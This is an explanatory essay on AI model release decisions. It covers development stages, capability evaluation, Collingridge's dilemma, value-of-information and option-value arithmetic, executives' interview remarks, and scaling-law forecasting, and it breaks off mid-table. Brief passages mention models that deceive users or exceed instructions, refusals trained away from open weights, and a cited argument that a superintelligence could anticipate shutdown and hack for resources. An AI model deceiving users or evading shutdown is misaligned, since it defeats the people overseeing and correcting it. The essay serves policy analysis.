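# Deciding whether to release an AI model after seeing what it can do

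## The question and the points at which a release can be decided

A handful of companies build large general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Each company has to decide whether to release its models, which means making them available outside the company, either to the public or to selected users. Developers often say they cannot decide in advance whether to release a future, more capable model, because nobody can know its abilities until it exists. They say this most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed definition of AGI or test for it.

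Can a developer wait until it has seen a powerful model to decide whether to release it, or must it make part of that decision earlier? Part of the decision has to wait, because a developer cannot weigh abilities it has not yet measured. But a model is developed in stages, and by the time anyone can examine the finished model, the developer has chosen to train it, paid for it, and often started using it inside the company.

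### One model from plan to publication

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that began with a mandate from the governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, divides a model's development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. For the question of release, it helps to divide the sequence at the points where somebody could still make a different choice.

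**The decision to train.** The developer knows least about the model at this point, with only a plan, a budget and its earlier models to go by. It also has the most freedom, because it can drop the project without harming anyone outside the organization. Some of its choices already affect the model it may later release. For instance, it can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but it has to do so before it has a model to examine.

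During pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses more computing power than any other stage. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They say these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate at which the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. The developer can test the half-trained model and stop the run, but it cannot recover the money already spent. Some abilities that appear during training, usually called emergent capabilities, are ones nobody could easily have predicted, even with full information about the set-up. From this stage on, somebody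 could also steal the file of weights, and the developer would have no way to recall the stolen copy.

**Further training.** Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Developers then train it on chosen examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. This takes less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour. Developers typically test the model between rounds of training and continue until they are satisfied with the results. Each test result applies only to the version tested, so another round of training may make it out of date.

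**First internal use** is the point at which the company that built a model starts using it in-house, which can be before any release. Staff may have the model write code or help with research, and the company begins to learn how it behaves on real work. The company can switch the model off at any moment but may not be able to undo what the model has already done. Outsiders can see very little of this stage, and a decision against release does not end internal use unless the company decides to stop that too.

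**Evaluation.** The company, sometimes with outside testers, now systematically examines what the model can do and how it behaves, while further training and internal use continue. It has already spent nearly all the development money. The remaining work mostly takes time, but that delay can hurt the company if a competitor releases first. Every option for release is still open, and under the argument for waiting, the company would decide at this point.

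In a **restricted release**, the company admits only selected users or switches off some of the model's abilities. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on machines that the company controls, so it can monitor use, narrow access or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

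At general release, the public, or any paying customer, can use the model, and the company learns from uses that no tester thought of. The company can still add filters, close accounts, correct faults or withdraw the model, but withdrawal becomes harder once other firms have built products that would stop working without it.

**Open weights.** The developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which will stop casual users, but nobody can delete the copies people have already saved. The developer cannot make those people install a correction or stop them from removing the protections it trained into the model. A developer may publish the weights on the day it first announces the model, going from full control to almost none in a single step.

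### What a test measures

A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone makes it try. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do when left to act, such as deceiving users or exceeding its instructions. A model that can write malicious software may almost always decline to, and a model with no dangerous skills may still habitually mislead its users. The difference matters for release because criminals seek out capabilities and work to get past refusals, while a bad propensity can harm people who ask for nothing harmful.

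Bengio and colleagues use *evaluation* for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after it goes into use. A *capability evaluation* is a test meant to show whether a model can perform a given kind of task. Its result depends on *elicitation*, which means getting the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. It also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and chances to retry in a test or a product. ("Scaffolding" means roughly the same thing.) Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of the most advanced systems vary with context, prompting, connected tools and the other systems they interact with.

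What the model can do always depends on how much effort someone puts into getting it to do a task. If it succeeds under fair conditions, the testers know it can do the task, but if it fails, either it lacks the ability or they did not try hard enough. In the second case, someone else with a better harness may succeed a month after release. The *evaluation gap* is the difference between what tests before release indicate and what a model does in real use.

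A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering out misuse, monitoring, or securing the weights. Most safeguards leave the ability in place, so the developer has to judge both how capable the model is and how well the safeguards work. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards and decisions, usually in the form "if the model can do this, then we will do that".

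A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and both depend on who gets the model and what safeguards are in place. Two companies could therefore get identical test results and reach opposite decisions about release without either misreading the results.

### Whether, when and in what form

People speak of "the release decision" as though it were one decision. It is at least three, and they call for different evidence.

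Deciding *whether* to release a model at all means comparing risk with benefit. A developer that decides against release can retire the model or keep it for internal use. Many discussions frame the comparison in terms of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Marginal risk changes when a competitor releases something similar, so a developer cannot assess it by examining only its own system. Judging each release by its marginal risk can also allow a large total increase, because a series of releases can each add an acceptably small amount.

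*When* to release depends more on readiness. A model that finds flaws in widely used software may be too dangerous to release this month but tolerable later, even with the same abilities, once its filters work and the software's makers have repaired the flaws.

A developer can release a model as a chat application, offer it through an API, let customers train it further, or publish weights that anyone may download. These forms differ in how much the developer can still observe and correct after release.

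Treating these decisions as one makes the case for waiting look stronger in some ways and weaker in others. A developer may be unable to say today whether it will release a model two years away, but it could still say that it will not publish the weights before it has watched the model in restricted use, or that it will promise no customer a date. Showing that open weights would be reckless also does not show that the developer should keep the model to itself.

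An organisation can also set the standard for a release before it reaches a verdict. In conventional risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then identifies and analyses the risks and compares the results with those criteria. It is less clear whether anyone can write a useful standard for abilities that nobody has yet seen.

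### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant controlling it, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

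Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later anyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard. Collingridge called the early situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the late one the "control horn". Effects are hard to predict early on, even with effort. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that young technologies are still changing shape, and that their effects become evident only as they spread through social and economic life. Change becomes hard later because technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

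Most attempts to escape Collingridge's dilemma have tried to improve prediction, which he thought hopeless. In his view, people deciding about a new technology do not know all the possible outcomes, so they cannot weigh them by probability. He advised them to prefer "corrigible" decisions, in which they could discover a mistake quickly and at little expense and undo its harm soon afterwards. Genus and Stirling list related measures from his work, including keeping several options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. By this standard, a restricted release is better than a general one, and publishing the weights is the worst option because nobody can correct it.

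Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on finding and fixing errors. To decide how much to spend, it must predict roughly how frequent and severe the errors will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy argues that under complete ignorance, there would be no reason to prefer the corrigible path. But he thinks prediction comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. This seems right, and it weakens Collingridge's premise more than his advice. An AI developer can reason from earlier models, so it is seldom as ignorant as the carmakers of 1908, even if it cannot be sure how closely a new model will resemble them.

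An AI model also differs from a car in a way that favours waiting. A developer can learn much about a finished model by studying it before anyone outside has it, while the developer still controls it. Nobody could have learned what cars do to cities by studying one car in a factory. But studying a model before release mainly shows what it can do. Collingridge was writing about social consequences, such as the effects on work, crime or politics when millions of people have a technology, and these appear only after release, however long the developer studies the model beforehand.

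### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers have to make decisions about AI before there is strong evidence about its benefits or risks. If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures that can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The capabilities of the best systems change noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly and major legislation usually takes years.

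The evidence dilemma closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the emphasis differs. Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change while people waited. In the evidence dilemma, a premature rule can also become hard to change, which is a respectable argument for waiting. The same applies to a company's own rules, since a badly chosen threshold could hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

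Some of the evidence that governments lack does not exist yet, because researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output or predict its behaviour in use from its test results. Developers have other evidence, because they know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests. Researchers may fill the scientific gaps in time, but time alone will not give governments the information that companies keep to themselves.

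In one respect, a developer is better placed than a government to decide about its own model, because it has the model and the test results and controls the release date. But its incentives are worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. A company that proposes to wait for evidence also decides how much to gather and when it has waited long enough.

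## The argument for waiting until the model can be examined

In interviews where the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed them on the question, two people who run AI companies explained why they would rather wait until a powerful model exists before deciding whether to release it. One mainly gave reasons for a developer to examine a model before releasing it, and the other gave reasons for letting everyone else see it.

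### Zuckerberg on looking at each release

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* is an interview with Meta's chief executive, released in April 2024 on the day Meta published the weights of two Llama 3 models. A third, much larger model was still training. Zuckerberg strongly favoured publishing weights. He expected outside developers to improve the models and make them cheaper to run, and he worried about one institution having far more powerful AI than everyone else. But he had not committed Meta to publishing everything it built, because he thought the technology's direction was too hard to predict. "You want to look at it with each release," he said. Meta would withhold the weights if there were "some qualitative change" in what a model could do and it felt that publishing them would be irresponsible.

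Patel asked what sort of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract. Any product can behave badly, he said, and this is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it. Meta had worked to stop Llama 2 from helping people commit violence, for example. So he would ask which bad behaviours Meta could not mitigate once it had seen them, rather than start from a list. He doubted that anyone could list all the possible harms up front. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company had by then arrived at 18 or 19 categories of harmful behaviour and had built AI systems to detect each one. He thought a similar list for AI models would take shape over time. Meta would consider its own observations and those of outside researchers, and then decide.

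Open-weight models have difficulty passing a test based on mitigation. Patel pointed out that anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals, and Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try. When Patel raised biological weapons, Zuckerberg suggested keeping certain knowledge out of the training data. That might still work after the weights are published, but the filtering happens before training, so a company that relies on Zuckerberg's test still has to guess some of the dangers in advance.

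### Sutskever on showing the AI

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the company still planned a "straight shot" at superintelligence. That would mean building AI far beyond human ability without releasing weaker products along the way. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He saw the attraction, because companies with products to sell are in a "rat race" that forces them into difficult trade-offs, and a company without products can stay out of it until it is ready. But he also thought it useful for the world to see powerful AI, since "that's the only way you can communicate it". In his view, people may find an essay about what AI will do interesting, but watching an AI do those things affects them far more.

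Sutskever later compared imagining future AI to imagining old age. A young person can talk about being old and frail, and can try to imagine it, but then goes back to a life in which it isn't true. He believed most people who work on AI are in the same position, because future systems will differ too much from what they see every day. His answer was "You've got to be showing the thing." Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, though he hedged about whether this would change his company's plans. He expected a gradual release even after a straight shot, and thought the only open question was what to release first.

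Sutskever also predicted that once AI feels powerful to the people building it, they will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will start to collaborate on it, and governments and the public will want to do something. If he is right, waiting improves people's judgement as well as their data, because the people writing a company's thresholds today do not yet really believe in the system they are writing about.

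The two positions are in tension because Zuckerberg wants to examine a model before outsiders have it, while Sutskever thinks outsiders will not understand powerful AI until they can see it. A developer can do some of both by releasing weaker systems early and using what happens as evidence about stronger ones. But then it has to decide about the weaker systems with less evidence than it will have later.

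### The argument step by step

Neither man set his reasoning out formally. Put together, the argument for waiting looks something like this:

1. Whether a developer should release a model depends on what the model can do and on how far the developer can limit the harm.
2. Before the model exists, nobody can know these things well enough to decide.
3. Once the model exists, the developer can find them out by examining it.
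4. Building and examining the model does little harm, and the delay costs little.
5. After examining the model, the developer can still refuse to release it.

The developer should therefore wait to decide until it has examined the model. Zuckerberg and Sutskever argued mostly for the first two premises. They took much of the rest for granted, although Sutskever's remark about the rat race is a reason to doubt the last premise.

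*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a broader argument for delay as a sceptic's reply to its own case. The sceptic argues that many of the problems people expect from superintelligence will arise only after it exists. If it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want, it can solve those problems, so alignment is the only one people need to work on now. Similarly, early work on a disease might matter only until AI can discover drugs. This argument for waiting for better tools gives little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the tool the developer would be waiting for is the system whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

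The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a formal version of the plan to test first and decide afterwards. They study a regulator who is unsure how much harm an algorithm will do and cannot observe how risky its developers think it is. The usual economic remedy is to tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others, but they find such a tax inadequate here because developers differ in their beliefs about the risk. Under the best policy in their analysis, an algorithm is either released immediately or first tried in a "sandbox", a restricted setting for experiments. The results of a trial determine whether the algorithm is released to the public or withdrawn. This supports waiting, but the policy is for a regulator acting on behalf of society, whereas Zuckerberg would leave the judgement to Meta.

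### What a test is worth

The *value of information* is how much better people expect to do if they learn something before choosing. Information that could not change their choice has no value in this sense.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 10, releasing a dangerous one does a net harm of 200, and withholding either brings 0. If the developer releases the model without testing it, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11. A developer that had to decide without testing should therefore withhold the model, which has an expected value of 0.

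Suppose a test could show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would release it in the 90% of cases where it is safe and withhold it in the rest, for an expected value of 9. Since the developer could get 0 without the test, the information is worth 9.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The developer gets the benefit from 90% of safe models, which contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. It also releases the 20% of dangerous models that the test misses, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.2 × 200, or 4, so being able to choose after testing is worth 4.1.

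| What the developer does | Average result if the model is safe (90%) | Average result if the model is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds without testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases without testing | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Follows a perfect test | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Follows the imperfect test | 9 | −40 | 4.1 |
| Follows the imperfect test, after a dangerous model has already done harm of 50 | 9 | −90 | −0.9 |

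With these payoffs, release makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 4.8%, where the expected benefit equals the expected harm. If the model passes the imperfect test, the chance of danger falls from 10% to 2.4%, and the developer can release it. If the model fails, the chance rises to 47%, and the developer should hold it back because the possible harm is so much larger than the benefit. Slightly more than half of the models that fail would have been harmless, so anyone in the company who wants to release one will have a respectable reason to dispute the result.

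A somewhat worse test would have no value. If it raised the same number of false alarms but caught fewer than about 60% of dangerous models, a pass would still leave the chance of danger above 4.8%, so the developer should withhold the model whatever the result.

The answer also depends on how bad the developer thinks a dangerous release would be. If the harm is 400 instead of 200, the value of the imperfect test drops from 4.1 to 0.1. Studying the model may not settle how large the harm would be, since much of it depends on what people outside the company do with the model.

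### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out a closely related idea for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be if left alone. An owner who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but developing it now settles the choice for both years. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value* and many later writers call option value.

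The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest whose owner can wait to learn how valuable it is before deciding whether to clear it. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, perhaps for its genetic information, preserving it after the wait is worth 320 and clearing it is worth 140. If it turns out to be less valuable, preserving it is worth only 60, while clearing it is still worth 140. The best choice depends on which case is true, and in this example waiting is worth more than committing now to either course.

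Fisher returned to the theory more than twenty years later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defined option value as the difference between two expected values. With his symbols changed to suit a decision about release, the formula is:

option value = E[max(R, W)] − max(E[R], E[W])

R is the result of releasing the model, W is the result of withholding it, and E means the expected value. The first term is the expected result if the developer learns the facts and then picks the better course. The second is the expected result if it commits to whichever course looks better on average without learning them. In the invented example, the first term is 9 and the second is 0, the larger of −11 and 0, so the option to wait for a perfect test is worth 9.

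Fisher proves that this value can never be negative. Intuitively, someone who learns more can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. The result also holds for people who are indifferent to risk, so a developer need not be especially cautious to see the point of waiting. But the formula leaves out any losses from waiting, which can be larger than the option value.

Waiting is most valuable before a step that nobody can undo. Suppose the developer could offer the model through an API and withdraw it after a tenth of the harm had occurred. The loss from a dangerous release would then be 20 instead of 200, and releasing without a test would be worth 7. A perfect test would raise this to 9, a gain of only 2, and the imperfect test would raise it to 7.7. Zuckerberg was talking about publishing weights, which nobody can recall, so his case for examining the model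 first is much stronger than it would be for a chat application.

Developers can also release a model gradually. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when a landowner can choose among many levels of development rather than all or nothing. Those conclusions may also need changing for a company that can start by releasing its model to a hundred users.

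Other considerations can matter more than option value in these decisions. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. An AI developer may likewise learn more by thinking harder about who would bear the harm and how large it might be than by refining a test.

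### Four conditions

The argument for waiting holds only if advance predictions of what the model can do are poor, examining the model is informative, little harm occurs before the decision, and the developer can still decide not to release it. Each condition can fail independently, and the example shows roughly how much a failure matters.

Developers are poor at predicting, before training, whether a model will be too dangerous to release. If they could tell, they could avoid the cost and risk of building it. A test is worth most when the developer is nearly undecided before testing. If the chance of danger were 1%, releasing the model untested would already be worth 7.9, and even a perfect test would add only 2. If the chance were 90%, a perfect test would be worth 1 and the imperfect test nothing, because even a model that passed it would probably be dangerous.

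Zuckerberg had some evidence that prediction is hard. Meta expected the improvement of its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to level off during training, but the model was still improving after about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). He also said that nobody in the industry could be sure the recent rate of progress would continue. Yet in the same interview he guessed that fraud, violence and similar harms would remain the practical problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. Meta was setting its priorities by this forecast of dangerous capabilities up to two generations ahead. Developers routinely rely on such forecasts, so they must have some basis for predicting what a model can do when they decide whether to release it.

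The argument for waiting assumes that observation is informative. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. A developer could spend a year examining a model and still be unable to tell whether it is safe, or the harms might appear only once many people use it.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster so that the harms come to light sooner and people can respond. The case for speed is stronger when society can reverse its choice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also assume that society learns about the risks over time, but they conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. They find that a faster-growing technology calls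 for slower adoption if the damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits.

Both papers are about how a technology spreads through an economy, so neither settles whether a company should release a particular model. Gans's reasoning is persuasive for harms that start small and can be corrected, such as bad advice or unreliable software. It is much less persuasive for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because society could learn that the harm was real through a single disaster.

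**Little harm comes before the decision.** In the last row of the table, a dangerous model does harm of 50 before the developer decides about release, perhaps because someone steals it or it causes an accident during internal use. This lowers the expected value by 5, from 4.1 to −0.9, so not training the model, which is worth 0, becomes the better choice. The same is true whenever the early harm exceeds 41 with the imperfect test, or 90 with a perfect one. A better test helps, but it cannot undo harm that happens before it gives a result.

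The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty for climate change. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover, but warming continues in the meantime, and some of that may be irreversible too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses in AI development, shows that a pause has to begin before the risk passes the chosen limit, last long enough to keep the risk below that limit once work resumes, and end before the developer's lead runs out. In some cases no pause can do all three. If a developer waits for a finished model before considering a pause, the risk may already have passed the limit.

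Waiting also does harm if the model would have done a lot of good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that this harm could be enormous for superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people now alive, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that medicine developed by superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400. On those figures, launching superintelligence immediately would increase life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above about 97%.

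When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, he finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when research progresses steadily but fairly slowly, because very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress usually means that waiting achieves too little. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

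This is close to the argument for waiting, but Bostrom's pause is worthwhile because people use it to make the system safer, whereas examining a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous. His figures also leave out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer delay if a catastrophe would prevent them from existing.

After testing a model, the developer can still decide not to release it. Fisher observed that information is valuable only because the decision maker can postpone the project. Similarly, a test has no value to a developer that will release the model whatever the result.

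A developer can lose most of the benefit of testing by overruling only some of the results. In the example, suppose it releases some of the models that fail the imperfect test, because a competitor is about to launch or because managers persuade themselves that the result was a false alarm. If it releases a quarter of the models that fail, the value of the choice falls from 4.1 to about 0.3. If it releases more than roughly 27% of them, it would do better never to release anything.

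Control could fail for very powerful systems, so a developer that plans to examine a superintelligence before deciding what to do with it may no longer be able to make that decision. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes some people's expectation that humanity will still have chances to intervene once superintelligence exists, for instance by withholding resources or shutting the system down. Such a system could find resources without human help, gain access to weapons by hacking, and anticipate an attempt to shut it down. This argument defines superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people at almost everything, so it does not apply to a model that merely writes good software.

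### What a promise to look commits a company to

Late in the 2024 interview, Patel raised what is probably the most serious objection to Zuckerberg's position. Other AI companies had written down concrete findings that would stop them from publishing a model's weights, or even from deploying it at all. Patel wished Meta had done the same, so that the company would be ready and other people would know what to expect. Zuckerberg conceded "a fair point on the existential risk side". He then said Meta was more focused on violence, fraud and other harms that people could already cause with its models.

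A company that promises only to decide once it has seen the model has not committed to anything. Meta could have published every later model or none without contradicting what Zuckerberg had said, because his test was whether Meta felt it was responsible to publish. No outsider or worried employee could have used a test result to show that the company had broken its word. Meta would also be choosing its standard after paying for the model, when a strict standard would cost it the most.

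The value of information is no reason for a developer to skip setting a standard beforehand. In the invented example, the developer could write down before training that it will release the model if it passes and withhold it if it fails. That plan is worth 4.1, the same as waiting for the result and then choosing sensibly. If the developer would otherwise overrule a quarter of its failed tests, and writing the plan down prevents this, the plan is worth much more than a free choice afterwards. The developer still has to wait for the result before acting, but it can decide in advance how to respond to each result it foresees.

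Zuckerberg's best reply is that developers cannot foresee all the results that matter, so a rule written before they see those results may forbid the wrong thing. Suppose the developer in the example bases its rule on an ability that has little to do with the real danger, and the rule catches only half of dangerous models while still stopping one safe model in ten. Following the rule is then worth −1.9, which is worse than never releasing anything, and a company bound by it would release dangerous models while believing it was acting responsibly.

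Meta's experience with social media supports this reply up to a point, since the company would have struggled to list all 18 or 19 categories of harm before it had users. But it worked them out by dealing with what people did on its networks, where it could remove a post or close an account. A developer that learns about a new category of harm after publishing a model's weights can't do anything similar about the copies people already have.

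The reply works well against a long, fixed list of forbidden behaviours, but less well against promises about how the company will decide, such as a promise to test each model for three months and show the results to outsiders. Even Zuckerberg's own test could become such a promise if Meta committed not to publish any weights until skilled testers had tried and failed to remove the protections by further training.

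A company can also agree to explain its decision afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues write that justifying a deployment decision means documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead, and that some regulatory frameworks, including one from the European Commission, require companies to give those reasons in a report on the model. They leave open whether safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, suit a technology that changes this quickly. A duty to give reasons restricts a company less than a threshold fixed in advance would, but it lets outsiders compare the reasons for one release with those for the next.

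## Predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained

The argument for waiting depends first on developers being unable to predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They can predict very accurately how well a large model will predict text, but anyone deciding about release wants to know which tasks it can carry out.

### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its *loss*, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6, so a lower loss means better predictions.

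A *scaling law* is an equation, fitted to past training runs, that relates loss to the scale of training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used for training (usually called compute) and L is the final loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The first term is a power law with a negative exponent b, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same proportion.

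To use the law, a developer trains a series of small models in the same way, records their losses, and finds the values of a, b and c that fit best. If it plots L − c against C on logarithmic axes, the points should lie close to a straight line, which it can extend to the size of the planned run.

Suppose c is 1.5 and a small model, trained with a ten-thousandth of the planned compute, has a loss of 3.5. The part that more compute can reduce is 2.0. If b is −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute cuts this part by about a fifth, and four increases bring it down to about 0.8. The developer would predict a loss of 2.3 for the large model. If b were −0.09, the loss would be about 2.37, so a modest error in the slope makes little difference to the predicted loss.

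A more detailed version, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the most widely used, has separate terms for model size and data: L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A developer can use it to decide how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data.

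### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI predicted with high accuracy GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law to models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's ability to write short programs, which it measured with a set of problems called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in compute. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions for it based on models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions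 were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method needs small models that sometimes succeed. OpenAI applied the law only to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts, because it could not reliably estimate very low pass rates. A developer worried about a new dangerous ability may have no small models that have ever succeeded.

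OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, also varied between exams in a way that nobody could have predicted from a curve of average loss. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human test takers, compared with around the 10th for GPT-3.5. In Codeforces programming contests, its rating was 392, compared with 260 for GPT-3.5, and both were below the 5th percentile.

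### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a large improvement in a rare skill may barely affect it. If one token in 100,000 depends on a specialised skill and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, the overall loss falls by only 0.00002.

The way testers score a task can also hide the connection. In a multiple-choice test, a model scores a point if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30%, it will pass when the three wrong answers have 25%, 25% and 20%, but fail when they have 40%, 20% and 10%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecaster has to know how the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers will change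 with scale.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often performance on particular tasks follows a simple curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their pretraining loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a useful trend.

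Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. Two research groups trained models on the same body of text and tested them on common-sense questions. One group's scores improved steadily, while the other's rose and fell. The groups differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used existing results from fairly small models, and they thought better methods might overcome some of the difficulty. Still, a developer can't assume that a curve it found for one task will hold for another, or even for the same task after it changes its methods.

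### The dispute over emergent abilities

An ability that is absent from small models and then appears in a large one would be the hardest kind to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they collected dozens of examples. In one example, the accuracy of GPT-3 models on a set of simple arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several tenfold increases in compute, then rose sharply in the 13-billion-parameter model.

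In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and roughly eight times as much compute, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what more scale would do.

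*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success at each step is independent of the others, its chance of completing the task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
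|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

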